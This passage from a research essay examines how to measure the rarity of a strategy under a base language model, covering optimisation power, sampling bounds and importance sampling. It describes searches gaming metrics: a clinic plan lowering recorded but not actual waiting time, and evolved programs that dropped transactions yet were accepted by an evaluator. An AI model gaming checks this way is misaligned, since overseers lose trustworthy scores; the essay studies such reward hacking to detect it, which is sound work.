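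The reachability method needs a list of states, the reachability of each state from every other, and a simulator to work out the baseline. Nobody has these for a real clinic, where the state includes every patient's health and every employee's plans. The method also needs a definition of inaction. If inaction means that the manager stops doing anything, the clinic soon fails in the baseline, and a plan that allowed the same failure would show no impact.

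### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target an optimiser hits. One ranks all possible outcomes by the optimiser's preferences and finds the share that rank at least as high as the outcome it achieved. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high).

If one outcome in a million is at least as good, the optimisation power is 19.9 bits, which is the same as 13.8 nats.

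The result depends on how one counts outcomes. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post, raises the question of what a "random try" means in this definition. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the optimiser did not act or took a default action. To compare a found solution with a base model, one could use the outcomes of the plans the model normally proposes.

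Even then, optimisation power would measure how good an outcome is rather than how unusual it is. Suppose one in 50 of the base model's plans would bring the recorded waiting time as low as late check-in does. Late check-in then has 5.6 bits (3.9 nats) of optimisation power, although its surprisal is 13.8 nats. A completely original plan that led to the worst possible outcome would score zero, because every outcome is at least as good.

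A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. The first is to make every digit differ from the one before, and the second is to encode a pleasant song. Only two sequences solve the first task, so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. The song scores fewer bits but seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see the short program. The commenter's objection is weaker when the reference is a language model's own output, since the model would also find the short program easily.

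Other commenters objected that the number of possible solutions is often unlimited and that the measure ignores how many attempts the optimiser made. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the essay that exact calculation is impossible for most real problems. For an open-ended plan, someone would have to rank the outcomes and assign each a probability. Late check-in, for instance, would rank high by recorded wait but not by actual wait.

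### Different methods, same result

Different strategies can produce the same outcome. A clinic might cut its average wait from 40 minutes to 15 by hiring another doctor or by handling repeat prescriptions over the phone. If the state is described only by waiting times, the two plans count as identical. Occupancy measures record the whole period rather than just its end, so they capture more of the method, but like behaviour descriptors, they depend on which variables the researcher includes.

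One strategy can also lead to different outcomes. Late check-in may be just annoying in July but send patients home in January. A simulation with only summer weather would not show this difference, and the designers of one that covered both seasons would have to decide how often each occurs.

A reviewer concerned only with harm can reasonably group methods that have the same effects, as long as the state description covers everyone the methods affect. This grouping is a mistake when measuring a strategy's novelty, because a search may reach an ordinary result by a method that the base model would almost never propose.

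## What it would take to validate a measure

A good measure of novelty should give a high score to any strategy that the base model would almost never propose. Checking this requires an estimate of how often the model proposes the strategy, which the search that found it does not provide. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise distinguishes finding a model failure from estimating its probability.

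### Counting a rare strategy

The direct approach is to sample independent answers to the original task and count how many use the strategy. If the strategy has probability P, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − P)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on P with 95% confidence:

P ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

| Samples, none with the strategy | Upper bound on its probability | Lower bound on its surprisal |
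|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 2.4 nats |
| 256 | 1.2% | 4.5 nats |
| 8,192 | 0.04% | 7.9 nats |
| 3 million | one in a million | 13.8 nats |

A count of zero gives only an upper bound on a strategy's probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when an event is much rarer than one in N, the count is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Estimating the probability takes more samples, because a count of k occurrences has a relative error of about 1/√k. To measure the probability of a one-in-a-million strategy to within about 10%, a researcher would need 100 occurrences, or about 100 million samples.

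Someone also has to classify every sample, and a model judge's false matches can easily outnumber the real examples of such a rare strategy. People could reread the flagged plans and remove the false matches, but they would not see the real examples the judge missed. If the judge misses one real example in five, the bound rises from 3/N to 3.75/N.

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* reduces this work when it compares an agent's approach with a large archive of human competition solutions. It uses embedding distance to find the nearest solutions, then has GPT-5 judge the approach against only those. The same filter would reduce the work of classifying millions of base-model answers. However, it might exclude plans that describe late check-in in very different words, which would make the strategy look rarer than it is.

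Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, counted on this scale by choosing behaviours that a text-matching rule can recognise, such as swearing or mentioning a goblin. They sampled a billion responses from a 0.8-billion-parameter model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, each limited to 50 tokens. Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 occurred at least 500 times, which keeps the relative error below 5%. The rarest of these had probabilities of about one in 100,000. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, for example, the model mentioned a goblin about once in 42,000 responses.

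These counts are about as close to ground truth as sampling can get, but they measure wording. Any simple text-matching rule would miss late check-in in some of the plans that use it.

### Comparing a search with its starting model

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) compares a search with independent samples from the same model. Its system, LIMEN, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to design the training of simulated agents. In each design, one program sets what the agent observes and another sets what earns it a reward. A search produces 30 designs in sequence, using the results of earlier ones to write the next. The researchers also sampled 30 designs per task independently and trained agents on each. The table shows how often the trained agents completed the task.

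| Task | Average of 30 independent designs | Best design from the search | Same design, retrained with ten random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing one object beside another in a grid | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Several ordered steps in a grid with four rooms | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot recovering from pushes | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Robot arm following a moving target | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

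The best independent design also scored far below the search's best on every task. Since both methods produced 30 designs, this is good evidence that feedback helps. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the search picked its winner using only three training runs per design, and the robot arm's result fell by 22 points on retraining. The gains on the grid tasks may also partly reflect longer training.

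The comparison provides much weaker evidence about rarity. None of the 30 independent designs did as well as the search's best, so the probability of an independent design being that good is below about 10% on each task.

The results also measure how well a design succeeds rather than which strategy it uses. In the four-legged robot task, an early design rewarded the robot for staying near its starting point only while it was upright. A later one gave this reward even when the robot was tilting and added new observations, and success rose from 32% to 55%. An independent design could have used the same idea with badly chosen weights and scored poorly. To find out how rare the idea is, someone would have to count every design that uses it, whether or not it worked. Jaswal and colleagues note that many features of the evolved designs resemble ones that practitioners write by hand, so the individual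 ideas may be familiar to the model.

Materials science offers a more objective check, because anyone can look up whether a proposed material is in a catalogue. *LLEMA* (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for materials with specified properties, such as stable semiconductors with a wide band gap. It compared four methods on four tasks, with the property requirements relaxed by 20%, and checked the proposals against the Materials Project, a public database.

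| Method | Already in the database | Met all the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 95.3% | 4.4% |
| With a memory of earlier proposals | 58.3% | 15.1% |
| With evolutionary mutation and crossover | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Full method, which adds rules from chemistry | 16.6% | 30.2% |

The search clearly moved away from recorded materials, but the database reflects what humans know and doesn't show which materials the model is likely to propose. The model alone proposed unrecorded materials 4.7% of the time, so proposing some unrecorded material has a surprisal of only 3.1 nats, though a particular one could be far rarer.

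The outcomes are also uncertain. When the database has no entry for a material, LLEMA relies on other models to predict its properties, and Abhyankar and colleagues acknowledge that experimental validation is limited.

### Five tests

To be validated, a measure would have to distinguish pairs of solutions that share a strategy from pairs that do not, match counted frequencies for common strategies, and extrapolate correctly to rare ones. It would also have to remain accurate when a search or training process optimises against it, and predict some consequence that people care about.

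The studies discussed so far provide some evidence on three of these tests.

| Measure | Separates known pairs | Holds up under optimisation | Predicts a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Not tested | No, when averaged per token | Tracks losses in what a model can solve, on average |
| Word overlap and embeddings | Only coarse differences | No | Mixed results as a search filter |
| Model judges | Mostly, in mathematics | No, as a training reward | Sets with more approaches contain a correct answer more often |
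| Behaviour descriptors | Yes, on 30 hand-made pairs | Depends on the environment | Mixed results in searches |
| Occupancy measures | Not tested | Mixed results as a penalty | Limit the loss of true reward, on average |

None of these studies compared a measure's scores with independent counts of how often common or rare strategies occur. Those two tests are the most directly relevant to rarity under the base model.

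**Known pairs.** The test pairs should include difficult cases, such as the plain and archaic versions of booked appointments, or late check-in and self-service kiosks. Annotators may find it easier to compare two solutions than to rate one. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* asks its annotators whether an attempt differs meaningfully from the agent's earlier attempts, and anchors the scale with examples. Changing a learning rate counts as routine, and switching from one model to a cross-validated ensemble as exploratory.

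Agreement with people about how novel solutions seem is not enough to validate a measure, because even perfect agreement would not show how rare each solution is for a base model. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between a model judge's novelty ranking of 30 solutions and the average ranking of five annotators. Individual annotators agreed much less with each other, with correlations of only 0.33 and 0.34 for two of the pairs.

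**Common strategies.** A researcher could sample 10,000 answers from the base model and sort them by strategy under a fixed rule. A strategy with a probability of 1% would appear about 100 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 10%. A measure of surprisal in nats should be 4.6 for that strategy and rise by 2.3 for each tenfold drop in frequency. Embedding distance has no such scale, so it would only need to rank the strategies correctly. The test should include several wordings of each strategy. Whoever does the counting should be independent of the measure, because a mistake common to both would look like agreement.

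**Rare strategies.** The next step is to predict the frequency of strategies that occur about once in 10,000 answers, then check the predictions against a fresh sample of a million. Importance sampling could make even rarer strategies measurable. It draws samples from a modified model q that uses the strategy often, perhaps because its prompt asks for it, and corrects for the change:

estimated P(c|x) = (1/N) Σ p(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ), where the sum runs over the samples that use strategy c.

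If q is 50,000 times as likely as the base model to write a plan, that plan counts as 1/50,000 of an occurrence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models produce harmful responses, and matches direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but devotes more of the effort to partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. It also reports better efficiency than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

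Importance sampling can badly underestimate a strategy's probability if q misses some of the ways the base model uses that strategy. Suppose 90% of the base model's late check-in plans have patients wait in their cars, and the rest have them wait on the pavement. If q produces only pavement plans, the estimate will be about a tenth of the true probability, and nothing in the samples from q will reveal the error. The strategy will then look 2.3 nats more surprising than it is.

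Xun and colleagues tested how well various methods cover a model's real examples of a rare behaviour. No method was both efficient and faithful on their 21 main tasks, and the less faithful methods gave less accurate probability estimates. Every method did worse on two behaviours that appeared in much longer responses and required a model judge to recognise. Strategies in full plans are more like these two behaviours than like mentions of goblins.

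**Optimisation.** This test requires many independent runs, because a search may only occasionally find a way to exploit a measure. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran three search methods 40 times per task, with 200 rounds in each run. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions in as little time as possible. In two of one method's 40 runs, the search produced a schedule containing a single transaction, and the evaluator accepted it. If an exploit of a novelty measure also appeared in 5% of runs, it would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

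Those two runs do not show how rare the exploit is for the base model. Each run included 200 rounds of feedback, so a rate of 5% per run is very different from a rate of 5% per independent answer.

The scheduling task also suggests how to test whether a measure is useful for safety. The single-transaction program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result, so anyone watching the scores would have noticed it. A program from another method left out about 45 transactions in one of three workloads and scored 4,973, only 13% above that method's best program that scheduled every transaction. A useful novelty measure would flag this second program without flagging many legitimate ones. To test this, researchers could collect programs that cheat and programs that don't, then check whether novelty scores identify the cheating programs better than task scores do.

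The same tests apply to outcome measures. Laidlaw et al. and Opryshko et al. studied whether distance from a base policy can limit reward hacking. They did not check whether that distance reflects how often a language model's plans lead to a given outcome, so their studies do not validate an outcome-space measure of novelty for such plans. For the clinic, validation would mean translating thousands of the base model's plans into simulator settings, running the simulator, and counting how often each kind of outcome occurs.

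### Scoring short statements

Estimating a strategy's probability might take less computation if a researcher scored short statements of it, though this is a suggestion rather than an established method. The researcher would write several one-sentence versions of the strategy, compute the probability of each as a complete answer to the original prompt, and add the probabilities. Scoring ten sentences takes far less computation than sampling millions of plans, and a short text has less wording that could obscure a rare choice.

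The sum would be too low because it leaves out every longer plan and every wording the researcher did not list, so the strategy would look rarer than it is. If ten statements of late check-in each have a surprisal of 20 nats, their combined surprisal is 20 − ln 10, or 17.7 nats, which is only an upper bound on the surprisal of the strategy.

Common strategies could help correct this bias. Suppose ten statements of booked appointments have a combined surprisal of 4.6 nats, but direct counting shows that the model proposes appointments half the time, which corresponds to 0.7 nats. Subtracting the excess of 3.9 nats from late check-in's 17.7 gives 13.8 nats. This correction works only if the listed statements capture the same share of each strategy's probability.

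That assumption could easily fail. The model might often write full plans in which several ordinary steps add up to late check-in, yet almost never state the idea in one sentence. The strategy would then still look rarer than it is. A vague statement such as "change how check-in works" would make it look too common, because the statement also covers kiosks. Before relying on the method for rare strategies, a researcher could measure these errors on several strategies that are common enough to count directly.
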